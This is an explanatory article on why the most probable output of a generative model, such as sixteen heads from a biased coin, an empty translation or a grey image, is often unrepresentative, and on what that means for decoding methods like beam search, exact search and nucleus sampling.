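# Why the most likely output is often unrepresentative, and what that means for safe generation

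## What is the difference between the most likely output and a representative one?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound resembling the examples it was trained on. Most such models learn a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible output, and then draw outputs from it. The most probable output is often a very poor example of what the model has learned. For instance, the most probable translation of a sentence can be an empty string, and the most probable image can be a blur. Part of the explanation is a basic fact about probability, which a bent coin can illustrate.

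Suppose the coin lands heads three times in four, and someone tosses it 16 times. The most probable sequence is sixteen heads, with probability (3/4)^16, or about 1%. Any particular sequence of twelve heads and four tails is 81 times less probable, because replacing a head with a tail divides the probability by three. But there are 1,820 such sequences and only one with no tails. Exactly twelve heads therefore come up 22.5% of the time, and eleven, twelve or thirteen heads come up 61% of the time. A person who saw only the most probable sequence would conclude that the coin never lands tails.

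An output's *likelihood* is the probability that the model assigns to it, and the *mode* is the output with the highest likelihood, here sixteen heads. *Sampling* means drawing an output at random according to these probabilities, as tossing the coin does. A *representative output* has the properties that samples usually have, so whether an output is representative depends on which properties matter. For example, twelve heads followed by four tails has a typical number of heads, but samples usually mix the heads and tails more.

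*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. An output's score is minus the logarithm of its probability, and entropy is the average score over samples. In bits (logarithms to base 2), each head adds 0.415 to the score and each tail adds 2, which averages to 0.811 per toss and 12.98 for the run. A run with twelve heads also scores 12.98. A run with sixteen heads scores 6.64, about half the entropy, so it falls outside the *typical set*, the outputs whose score is close to the entropy.

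A continuous quantity, such as a length or a pixel's brightness, has zero probability of taking any one exact value, so a model assigns a *density* instead, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume around a point. Densities depend on which measurement describes the data. Suppose squares are equally likely to have any side length between 1 and 3 centimetres. The density of side length is the same throughout that range. But the half of the squares with sides under 2 centimetres have areas between 1 and 4 square centimetres, while the other half have areas from 4 to 9, and the density of area is highest at the smallest square. Re-expressing the same data can therefore move a mode or create one, but it doesn't change the squares that sampling produces.

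### How generative models draw and score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker for the end of the text. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, write the probability of a whole text y after a prompt x as the product of these steps, p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|y₁, x) · …, so a text's likelihood is easy to compute exactly. The mode, which is the most probable text, is harder to find because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Searching for it is called *MAP decoding* (maximum a posteriori). Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, only approximates this search. Suppose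 the first word is "The" with probability 0.6 or "No" with probability 0.4. No continuation of "The" has a probability above 0.2, but one continuation of "No" has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a text with a probability of at most 0.12, while the most probable text starts with "No" and has a probability of 0.36.

A normalizing flow begins with random numbers. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, define it by a simple distribution and a series of reversible transformations. The simple distribution is usually a Gaussian, the bell curve, in as many dimensions as the data. To generate, the program draws a point z from the Gaussian and pushes it through the transformations to get an image x = f(z). To score an image, it runs the transformations backwards, looks up the density of the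 point where it lands, and corrects for how much they stretch or squeeze space along the way:

p(x) = p_z(f⁻¹(x)) · |det Df⁻¹(x)|

The last factor is the change in volume, the same correction that makes small squares dense when measured by area. Flows therefore give an exact likelihood, but every layer must be reversible, and for years flows performed worse than other image models. *STARFlow-V* (2025) describes their recent return, with a flow called STARFlow competing with leading diffusion models at generating images from text. It also extends the method to video.

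A variational autoencoder, or VAE, also starts from Gaussian noise, usually with far fewer numbers than the image has pixels. A network called the decoder turns this code z into an average image, and the program draws the output from a narrow Gaussian around it. Many codes could have led to the same image, so its likelihood is an integral over all of them, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, which is intractable for a realistic network. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) derives the usual substitute, a lower bound on log p(x) called the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. It relies on a second network, the encoder, which estimates which codes could have produced x. The bound falls short of log p(x) by the *KL divergence* between the encoder's estimate and the true distribution of codes given x. KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they are the same.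 Because this gap can vary from image to image, the image with the higher bound does not necessarily have the higher likelihood.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds Gaussian noise to an image in many small steps until it is almost pure noise, and a network learns to predict the noise at each stage. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time and often adding a smaller amount back. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, derives the training objective from an ELBO like the VAE's, so the easiest likelihood estimate to get from a diffusion model is again a bound.

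The log-likelihood can, in principle, be computed exactly. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) describes a deterministic counterpart of the noisy process, the probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation), which carries noise to images along smooth paths and has the same distribution as the noisy process at every noise level. Adding up the change in volume along a path gives the log-likelihood. In practice, a computer has to integrate the equation numerically, and for high-dimensional data it usually estimates the change in volume by random sampling, with methods that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. If the network is imperfectly trained, the distributions of the two processes can also differ, and the computed likelihood is then that of the deterministic one.

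Masked diffusion language models apply diffusion to text by starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over several passes. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-likelihood, as a weighted average, over all proportions of hidden tokens, of how well the model restores them. It is only a bound because the blanks can be filled in many different orders to produce the same text, and the ELBO averages the log-probability over random orders. If a deterministic rule chooses which blank to fill next, only one order leads to a given text, and *DUEL* (2026) proves that the likelihood is then exact.

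Drawing samples from a distribution and scoring points by their probability are separate abilities. Generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a second network that tells its images from real ones, draw samples but provide no density. Tewari recounts proofs that either task can be hard when the other is easy. Kearns and colleagues found a class of distributions that a program can efficiently learn to generate but, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, cannot efficiently score. Naor constructed distributions that are easy to score but, under cryptographic assumptions, hard to sample from.

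A classifier does a different job from either of these. It takes an input x and returns the *category probability* p(c|x), the probability that x belongs to category c. For any one photograph, these probabilities sum to one across the categories, but they need not sum to one across photographs, and they do not measure how common or natural a photograph is. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares an ordinary classifier to a person who knows only how to tell German from Portuguese, and who might label Finnish as one of them with near certainty. A fluent speaker of both would notice that Finnish is neither.

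The fluent speaker corresponds to a model of the *class-conditional distribution* p(x|c), the distribution of the members of a category. Such a model can also classify inputs. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) describes computing the likelihood of the input under every category, then using Bayes' rule to convert these likelihoods into category probabilities. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of categories. The resulting probabilities reflect only how the categories compare, so an input that is extremely improbable under all of them can still be assigned to one with near certainty.

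### Three things to maximise

Put the coin in a bag with two others, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one with tails on both sides. Someone takes out a coin without looking, tosses it 16 times and records the run x. Let the category c be the runs made with the three-in-four coin. Sampling p(x|c) just means tossing that coin, and it gives about twelve heads in a varying order. A system that maximises instead could be maximising any of three quantities, and in this example each has a different answer. (The notation "argmax" stands for the x at which a quantity is highest.)

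The most probable output overall, argmax p(x), is sixteen tails, because the two-tailed coin is drawn from the bag a third of the time and always lands tails. Unlike sampling from p(x|c), this search does not condition on the category.

The most probable member of the category, argmax p(x|c), is always sixteen heads, but sampling from the same distribution would produce that run once in a hundred attempts.

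The output most likely to belong to the category, argmax p(c|x), is a run with one head and fifteen tails. The head rules out the two-tailed coin and every tail is evidence against the nine-in-ten coin, so the probability that the three-in-four coin produced this run is above 99.999%. But sampling from p(x|c) would produce a run with one head only about once in 90 million attempts. Such a run is extremely improbable for the three-in-four coin and far more improbable for the other coins.

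The quantities are closely related, which may be why people confuse them. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that adding log p(x) to log p(c|x) before maximising turns the search for the surest member into the search for the most probable member, up to errors in the models. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, bring sampling into the same scheme with a rule for changing an image step by step:

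new x = x + ε₁ · (gradient of log p(x)) + ε₂ · (gradient of log p(c|x)) + noise

A gradient is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The procedure increases p(c|x) if it follows the classifier term alone, and p(x|c) if it weights both gradient terms equally. If it also adds noise of the right size, it samples from p(x|c), apart from small errors from taking finite steps.

The noise changes the kind of answer the procedure gives. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, considers a distribution with half of its probability near each of two separate peaks. An optimiser can return just one peak and be correct, but a sampler has to visit both equally often.

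### Three causes of unrepresentative outputs

When maximisation returns an odd output, the cause may be the geometry of high-dimensional distributions, errors in the learned model, or an objective that doesn't measure representativeness.

The most likely output can be unrepresentative even when the model is perfect. In the sixteen heads example, the probabilities are exactly right and the search makes no mistake, yet the result is unlike almost every run. This happens because there are so many typical runs that each has only a small probability. A little bad data can produce the same effect. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that if good answers to a prompt are very diverse and a tiny fraction of the training data consists of a few identical bad ones, a bad answer becomes the most likely one. A perfectly trained model would also give that answer the highest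 probability, but its samples would still be good nearly every time.

Errors in the model can also make its most likely output unrepresentative. A learned distribution departs from the true one somewhere, and a search for the maximum tends to find the places where the learned probability is too high. Suppose a model of the coin is nearly right but gives one of the 65,536 possible sequences, say strict alternation of heads and tails, a probability of 2%. Sampling would produce that sequence about once in fifty attempts, whereas maximisation would return it every time.

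The single head with fifteen tails illustrates the remaining cause. The coins are known exactly, the category probability is correct and the search is perfect, so neither a better model nor more computing would help. The problem can also occur without many dimensions. If the two-tailed coin is removed from the bag and there is only one toss, tails is the strongest evidence for the three-in-four coin, even though that coin usually lands heads.

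A translation system's most probable output may be an empty string either because the system learned badly or because it learned correctly from data in which some translations were missing. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) therefore argues that before blaming model error for a bad mode, one has to show that the training data's distribution did not already imply it.

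## Why is the most probable point of a high-dimensional distribution atypical?

In 16 tosses of the three-in-four coin, the most probable sequence is sixteen heads, which comes up about once in a hundred runs. In 1,000 tosses, the most probable sequence is a thousand heads, which has probability (3/4)^1000, or about 10^-125, and practically never comes up. Any particular sequence of 750 heads and 250 tails is less probable by a factor of about 10^119, with a probability of about 2^-811, or 10^-244. But there are about 5 × 10^242 such sequences, and together they account for about 3% of all runs. Sequences with slightly more or fewer heads account for most of the rest, so about 95% of runs have between 723 and 777 heads.

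As runs get longer, the mode becomes exponentially more probable than any single typical sequence. But the number of typical sequences grows even faster, so the mode becomes very rare.

### The typical set

Let n be the number of tosses and H the entropy of a single toss, here 0.811 bits. For a chosen tolerance ε, the typical set contains every sequence x that satisfies

|−(1/n) · log₂ p(x) − H| ≤ ε

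A sequence is typical if its score per toss is within ε of the entropy per toss. With 16 tosses and ε = 0.1 bits, the typical set consists of the sequences with 11, 12 or 13 heads, and 61% of runs fall in it. With 1,000 tosses and the same ε, it consists of the sequences with 687 to 813 heads, and only a few runs in a million fall outside it.

This improvement follows from the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent draws of a quantity approaches its expected value. Because the tosses are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tosses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

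−log₂ p(x) = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂) − … − log₂ p(xₙ)

Each term is 0.415 for a head and 2 for a tail, and its expected value is H by the definition of entropy. The sum divided by n is an average of n independent draws, so it approaches H as n grows, a result called the *asymptotic equipartition property*. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of falling outside the typical set is at most σ²/(nε²), where σ² is the variance of one toss's score. For the coin, σ² is 0.47, so the bound guarantees that at least 95% of 1,000-toss runs are typical, though the true figure is much higher.

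In the chapter "The Source Coding Theorem" of *Information Theory, Inference and Learning Algorithms*, MacKay (2003) prints fifteen random strings of 100 binary digits, in which each digit is 1 with probability 0.1. The strings contain between 7 and 16 ones, and their negative log-probabilities (base 2) range from 37.3 to 65.9 bits, compared with an entropy of 46.9 bits. The most probable string is all zeros, with a negative log-probability of only 15.2 bits. It is over four million times more probable than the most probable of the fifteen samples, but it would still come up only about once in 38,000 draws.

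The definition also gives the size of the typical set. Each typical sequence has a probability of at least 2^(−n(H+ε)), and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2^(n(H+ε)) of them. Each also has a probability of at most 2^(−n(H−ε)), so it takes nearly 2^(n(H−ε)) of them to reach a total close to 1. So there are roughly 2^(nH) typical sequences, each with a probability of about 2^(−nH). For 1,000 tosses of the coin, that is about 2^811 of the 2^1000 possible sequences, a minute fraction that still has almost all of the probability.

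Like the mode, even a long list of the most probable sequences can miss almost all of the probability. The Stanford Data Compression Class's *Asymptotic Equipartition Property* explains that any collection exponentially smaller than the typical set has a negligible share of the probability. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, no typical sequence of 1,000 tosses has a probability above 2^-711, so a list of the 2^700 most probable sequences would include the actual result less than once in 2,000 runs.

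The word "equipartition" is a little misleading because it suggests that typical sequences are equally probable. MacKay cautions in *The Source Coding Theorem* that only the logarithms of their probabilities are similar. For example, a particular run with 777 heads is about 6 × 10^25 times more probable than a particular run with 723, though both are typical. So even among typical outputs, a large difference in likelihood need not indicate a difference in quality.

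Words in a text and pixels in an image depend on one another, unlike coin tosses. The derivation needs only that the average score per symbol approaches a fixed value as the sequence gets longer. The Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem proves this for dependent sources whose statistics stay the same over time and can be estimated from any one long sample. Real text meets these conditions only approximately.

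### Gaussian distributions in many dimensions

The same is true of continuous data, with volume in place of the number of sequences. One example is a set of d independent numbers, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is the kind of noise that normalizing flows and diffusion models start from. The density at distance r from the centre is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre and falls as r increases.

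The probability of landing at a given distance also depends on how much space there is at that distance. In two dimensions, a thin ring has an area proportional to r. In three, a thin shell has a volume proportional to r², and in d dimensions the volume is proportional to r^(d−1). Multiplying density by volume gives the distribution of the distance:

p(r) ∝ r^(d−1) · e^(−r²/2)

At small r the first factor is close to zero, and at large r the second is. The product peaks at r = √(d−1).

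We can also find where samples lie without geometry. The squared distance r² is the sum of the squares of d coordinates, and each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so r² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). This puts r close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however many dimensions there are. As d grows, the shell that contains the samples moves outwards without getting thicker.

In 100 dimensions, about 84% of samples from a standard Gaussian lie between 9 and 11 units from the centre, and more than 99% lie between 8 and 12. A sample lands within 5 units of the centre less than once in ten trillion draws. The density is about 2 × 10^16 times higher at a distance of 5 than at 10, but a ball of radius 5 has 2^100 (about 10^30) times less volume than a ball of radius 10.

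The log-density at the centre is r²/2 higher than at a point at distance r from the centre. For a typical sample, that difference is about d/2 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), with a standard deviation of √(d/2). In 100 dimensions it is 50 nats, give or take 7, so the density is about 5 × 10^21 times higher at the centre than at a typical sample.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has d = 3,072 dimensions. If every value is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and unit variance, samples lie about 55.4 units from the centre. The log-density at the centre exceeds that at a sample by 1,536 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 39, so the centre is about 10^667 times denser than a typical sample. If zero stands for medium grey, samples look like television static, while the mode, at the centre, is a plain grey square.

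Simulations agree with these formulas. In *Typical Sets and the Curse of Dimensionality* (2017), a case study for the statistical modelling program Stan, Bob Carpenter drew 10,000 samples at each of several dimensionalities up to 256. In one dimension, the median sample has nearly the same log-density as the mode. In 256 dimensions, the median sample has a log-density of −363, compared with −235 at the mode, and 99.5% of samples are below −336.

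Samples almost never fall near the centre, even though each coordinate, taken alone, is more likely to be near zero than near any other value. A single coordinate is between −1 and 1 about 68.3% of the time, but the chance that all 100 coordinates are in that range is 0.683^100, or about 3 in 10^17. A small ball placed at the centre is more likely to contain a sample than a ball of the same size anywhere else, but there is so much more room away from the centre that nearly all samples fall there.

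People show a similar pattern. In *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal*, Vowels (2022) recounts how Gilbert Daniels compared 4,063 US Air Force men with the average on ten body measurements and found none near the average on all ten. Body measurements are correlated, so Vowels also examined a Dutch survey of 6,811 people's political attitudes, in which many of the 58 variables were correlated and some were far from Gaussian. Respondents' average distance from the mean respondent still grew roughly as the square root of the number of variables, although the distances were slightly smaller on average than for independent Gaussians and varied more.

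People are rarely near the mean when they can vary in many ways that are at least partly independent. The growth in average squared distance isn't enough to show this, because once each variable has a standard deviation of 1, that average equals the number of variables whatever the correlations. If all 58 answers rose and fell together, the survey would effectively have one dimension, and plenty of people would be close to average on everything.

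### The mode depends on the units

The grey square is the mode of Gaussian noise when brightness is measured in the units that make the noise Gaussian. In other units the mode can be somewhere else. A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose the natural logarithm of a quantity x follows a Gaussian with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation σ = 1. The quantity itself then has a *log-normal* distribution, with density

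p(x) = 1/(x√(2π)) · e^(−(ln x)²/2)

In log units, the density is highest at ln x = 0, which is x = 1. In the original units, the density has an extra factor of 1/x, because a short interval on the log scale covers a width proportional to x on the original scale. This factor shifts the peak. Setting the derivative of the log-density to zero gives −1 − ln x = 0, so the mode is x = 1/e, or about 0.37. The same kind of correction makes small squares dense when measured by area.

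Both answers are correct. The probability that x lies between any two values is the same on both scales, and so is the median of x, which is 1. But the density peaks at a different value of x on each scale.

In many dimensions the disagreement becomes extreme. For 100 independent log-normal quantities, the mode in the original units has every quantity equal to 0.37, and its log-density is 100 nats above the average for samples. In log units the same point has every coordinate equal to −1, so it lies √100 = 10 units from the centre, which is the typical distance, and its log-density is exactly average. So whether this point is the mode or a member of the typical set depends on the choice of scale.

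Statisticians who use Stan have disagreed about whether the typical set depends on the choice of parameters. Gelman (2020), in *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, quotes Michael Betancourt's description of it as an object that does not, and argues that this is wrong if entropy defines the set. Changing the parameters adds a term to the log-density that varies from point to point, so different points end up close to the average log-density. A reply in the Stan forum discussion of the same title accepts that modes, entropies and entropy-based typical sets all change with the parameters. It proposes describing concentration through probabilities and expected values, which do not change. Samples therefore still tend to share certain average properties after a change of parameters, even though the entropy formula picks out a different typical set.

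The most likely point of a continuous distribution depends on the coordinates in which density is measured. Any single continuous quantity can be re-expressed as its percentile rank, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, so its density is flat and has no mode. A normalizing flow gives every image two sets of coordinates, the noise z and the pixels x. The point z = 0 has the highest density in noise coordinates, but the image it produces does not necessarily have the highest density in pixel coordinates, because the flow stretches space by different amounts in different places.

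Text and digital images are discrete, so the most probable output does not depend on a density, but it does depend on what counts as one output. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, while the most probable number of heads is 750. Similarly, a language model might divide the probability of one answer among thousands of wordings, so that each is less probable than the only wording of a rarer answer.

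### Where the argument stops

The mode is separated from the samples only when there are enough dimensions. Gelman simulated a Gaussian in 10 dimensions, where the average log-density is −14.18 and the mode's is −9.19. A band of one nat either side of the average contains only 34% of samples. A band of five nats either side contains 97%, but also the mode. So under the standard definition, a typical set wide enough to hold nearly all the samples can include the mode, which it is supposed to exclude. Gelman notes that taking the central 99% of log-densities instead would leave the mode out. With 100 dimensions the problem disappears, because the mode is about seven standard deviations from the average.

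The mode can also be representative when the output varies little. The most probable output has the lowest score, which cannot exceed the average score, the entropy. The mode's probability is therefore at least 2^(−H), where H is now the entropy of the whole output. If the entropy is 1 bit, the mode has at least half the probability, and if it is 0.1 bits, the mode has at least 93%. When a question has one correct answer with one natural wording, and a model has learned it, searching for the mode and sampling will usually give the same result.

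Whether the most probable output is typical depends on the entropy of the complete output, which can be large even when the entropy per symbol is small. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.08 bits per toss. A sequence of 16 tosses is all heads 85% of the time. A sequence of 1,000 tosses has a total entropy of 81 bits and is all heads about once in 23,000 runs.

Mixtures cause a different problem. Suppose a bag contains the three-in-four coin and the two-tailed coin, and someone picks one at random and tosses it 1,000 times. Half of all runs are all tails, which scores 1 bit. The others score around 812 bits, so the entropy is about 407. The only sequences that score within 100 bits of 407 have at least 943 heads, and neither coin ever produces those in practice. The formula for the typical set therefore selects sequences that never occur in practice and leaves out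 a mode that occurs half the time. Scores do concentrate for each coin, but the law of large numbers doesn't make them concentrate around the average across coins, because the coin is chosen only once.

Even where nearly every sample is in the typical set, an output can be in the set without resembling a sample, because membership depends only on log-probability. For a fair coin, every sequence of a given length is equally probable, so all of them are typical, including all heads. For the three-in-four coin, 750 heads followed by 250 tails has exactly the average log-probability. One of Gelman's readers noted that in the 10-dimensional Gaussian, the points (√10, 0, …, 0) and (1, 1, …, 1) both have the average log-density, though neither looks like a random draw. In the noise image, setting one colour value 55.4 standard deviations from grey and leaving the other 3,071 at grey gives a log-density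 typical of static.

Such oddities make up a negligible share of the typical set's probability, so a sampler will almost never produce one. A search for outputs with a particular log-probability might return one, because a grey square with one extreme value can have the same log-probability as static.

An output far outside the typical set can also look fine. The centre of a Gaussian is closer to samples than they are to each other. In 3,072 dimensions, it is about 55 units from a typical sample, while two samples are about 78 units apart. The centre also has the smallest average squared distance from the samples, so it is a sensible guess when only that distance matters. Vowels gives the example of a manufacturer who wants a part without blemishes. Each part has its own small flaws, so one that matched the average in every respect would be a statistical outlier, but it would be exactly what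 the manufacturer wanted.

The most probable photograph can also be atypical. Suppose a camera adds faint, independent Gaussian noise to each of the 3,072 values in a picture of a fixed scene. The most probable photograph has no noise, and its log-density is 1,536 nats above that of a typical photograph, however faint the noise is. If the noise is too faint for a viewer to see, the noiseless photograph will look normal. The grey square's log-density exceeds that of typical static by the same 1,536 nats, but anyone can see that the square is not static.

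## What is the most probable text under a language model?

A language model assigns a probability to every text, including the empty text, because the first token drawn can be the marker that ends the text. For many prompts and several models, the empty text is the most probable one. Researchers did not report this until 2019, because the usual search methods examine only a tiny share of the possible texts and generally miss the most probable one.

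### Searching for the mode

*Beam search* extends greedy decoding by keeping several unfinished texts instead of one, and the number it keeps is the beam size. With a beam size of 5, the program tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one and keeps the five most probable. It then extends each of the five with every token, which for a vocabulary of 32,000 gives 160,000 candidates, and again keeps the five most probable. Texts that have reached the end marker stay on the list without growing, and the program stops when the most probable text on the list is finished. A beam size of 1 is greedy decoding. In the earlier example, a beam size of 2 would keep both "The" and "No" as openings and find the text that greedy decoding misses.

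Beam search can still discard the beginning of the most probable text. *Making the Most of your Model* points out that the program computes the probability of the empty text at the first step, since it is the probability of drawing the end marker immediately. Suppose this is 1 in 2,000. If five first words have higher probabilities, the empty text drops off the list and doesn't return, even if every text that replaced it ends up with a probability of 1 in a million.

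Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, described a search that always finds the mode, the most probable text. Every added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so a text only becomes less probable as it grows. If the search has already found a finished text with a probability of 1 in 5,000, it can discard any unfinished text less probable than that, along with all its continuations. The first threshold is the probability of the text found by beam search. The search then extends one text token by token until it ends or falls below the threshold, goes back to the most recent point with an untried token, and continues from there. Whenever it finds a more probable finished text, it raises the threshold to that text's probability. When no tokens are left to try, the most probable finished text found is the mode.

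There are about 10^90 texts of twenty tokens, but the threshold rules out nearly all of them. The probabilities of all beginnings of a given length add up to at most 1, so at most 5,000 of them can have a probability of 1 in 5,000 or more. According to *Making the Most of your Model*, exact search on one translation model usually visited fewer than a million beginnings.

The threshold helps much less when the mode is very improbable. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that finding the most probable text is NP-hard in general. A program that could always find it quickly could also quickly solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. One of these is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true.

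Pachet and Roy turn any formula with m true-or-false variables into a language model whose first m tokens set the variables by fair coin flips. The model then checks whether these values make the formula true, which takes little computation. If they do, the text ends there, with a probability of 2^-m. If they don't, the model adds one of two extra symbols at random before ending, so each of those texts has a probability of 2^-(m+1). Texts that solve the formula are therefore twice as probable as texts that don't, so finding the most probable text would show whether the formula has a solution.

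Sampling from this model takes at most m + 2 steps, but with 100 variables, exact search might have to examine 2^100 beginnings. The proof concerns the worst case, and exact search is often feasible on translation models, partly because the empty text immediately gives the search a fairly high probability threshold.

### Better search, worse translations

In older statistical translation systems, widening the beam usually improved translations or at least did no harm. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that in neural systems quality fell when the beam was too wide, mainly because the translations became shorter. The best beam size was between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, as measured by BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search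 Curse*, noted that many other researchers saw a decline beyond beam sizes of just 5 or 10.

Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English sentences into German with a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They compared three ways of searching for the most probable translation, including exact search, which is guaranteed to find it.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
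|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The system translated well only because its search usually failed to find the mode, the most probable translation. Even with a beam size of 100, the search missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences. Exact search did worst on long sentences. For almost all of those with more than 40 tokens, the mode was an empty translation.

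Stahlberg and Byrne then ruled out any translation less than a quarter as long as its source. Exact search still produced translations that were too short, many of them between 30% and 50% of the source's length. They concluded that the model had a general bias towards short outputs. But when they required the same length as the human translation, the most probable translations were reasonable. Exact search scored 37.9, slightly better than the 37.0 that beam search scored on the same sentences.

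### What samples look like

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued that researchers were judging translation models by a single unusual output. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples for every test sentence. For German, the distinct translations among these samples together accounted for only 7% to 9% of the probability on average. For Sinhala and Nepali, which have little training data, they accounted for less than 1%.

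The beam search translation was among the 1,000 samples for just under half of the German test sentences, but for only 5% to 8% of the Sinhala and Nepali ones. A translation with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear in 63% of sets of 1,000 samples, so most of the beam search translations for Sinhala and Nepali must have been less probable than that. The empty text was also rare. It appeared in the samples for 3% to 33% of test sentences, depending on the language pair, and usually only once per sentence.

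Eikema and Aziz also compared samples and beam search output with human translations of sentences kept out of the training data. The samples were generally closer to the human translations in length, in word frequencies and in which words occurred together. Beam search output was usually too short. A model whose samples have about the right length has learned roughly how long translations are, even if its most probable output is empty.

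A representative translation can still be a poor one. Single samples averaged 22.4 on the test sentences under METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, while beam search averaged 28.6. Eikema and Aziz therefore proposed generating many samples and choosing the one most similar to the rest, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

### Repetition and nucleus sampling

In open-ended writing, maximisation fails in another way. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that beam search and similar methods produce text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. According to *Making the Most of your Model*, it also found that human text has a much lower probability per token than beam search text, and that this probability varies much more from token to token in human text.

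A looping text is usually not the mode. Loops come from searching one token at a time. Once a text contains the word "cat" twenty times in a row, a model gives a very high probability to a twenty-first, so the search continues the loop. But the text has to end eventually, and *Making the Most of your Model* explains that the end marker becomes less probable the longer the loop continues. The complete text therefore tends to have a low probability, and exact search returns an empty output instead.

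Sampling avoids most loops but sometimes picks unsuitable tokens. At each step, a model spreads a little probability over thousands of them. If together they have 1% of the probability at every step, about 87% of 200-token texts will contain at least one, which then affects the tokens that follow.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed *nucleus sampling* to remove this tail. At each step, the program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose total exceeds a chosen level, and samples from that set after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the level is 0.9, the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, and thousands of others share the remaining 0.05. The program samples from the top three, with probabilities of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. If one token has a probability of 0.97, the program keeps only that one. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam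 Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) contrasts nucleus sampling with top-k sampling, which keeps the same number of tokens however spread out the distribution is.

In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical reason why such cutoffs work. They prove that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has nonzero probability under the true distribution. Nucleus sampling thus compensates for small model errors across many tokens.

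Researchers still commonly warn about maximisation. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) lists empty outputs, repeated phrases and copies of the input among the errors that wider beams can produce. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, also links maximisation to repetitive text, but notes that greedy decoding is still widely used.

### The modes of LLaMA models

Translation models are small and specialised, but in *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on three general models with seven billion parameters each. They searched for the most probable response to each of 1,000 prompts. One of the models, LLaMA, is a base model trained to continue text of many kinds. The other two, Alpaca and Guanaco, are versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. The paper also describes ten of the most probable responses from each model, chosen at random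 from those that were not empty.

| Model | Empty modes | Average probability of the empty text | Degenerate among ten non-empty modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 | 4 |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 1 in 56,000 | 1 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 | 2 |

The degenerate responses from LLaMA and Guanaco repeated all or part of the prompt. The one from Alpaca was a tag meaning "no output", which was the mode for 46 of the 1,000 prompts. Including these, at least 20.6% of Alpaca's modes were useless. But judging from a small sample of ten responses, most of the modes of both instruction-following models were adequate answers, though some of Guanaco's contained factual errors.

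The mode, or most probable output, tended to be good for prompts with a single correct answer. Alpaca's mode was the first 151 tokens of the preamble when it was asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, but was empty when it was asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University. The paragraph could be shorter than the recitation, but there are vastly more ways to write it.

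These models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Yoshida and colleagues could not search the largest models available at the time, so their figures do not show how often the best current models have an empty mode.

### Why is the empty text so probable?

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, and some evidence supports them. The most probable output of their strongest translation system was empty for 25.8% of sentences, about half the rate of their main system. The clearest case of model error is a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that Yoshida and colleagues trained to write the last sentence of five-sentence stories. Although the training stories had endings, the most probable ending was empty for 28.7% of test stories. These empty endings typically had a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. *Making the Most of your Model* suggests that the extra training did not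 fully replace what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end.

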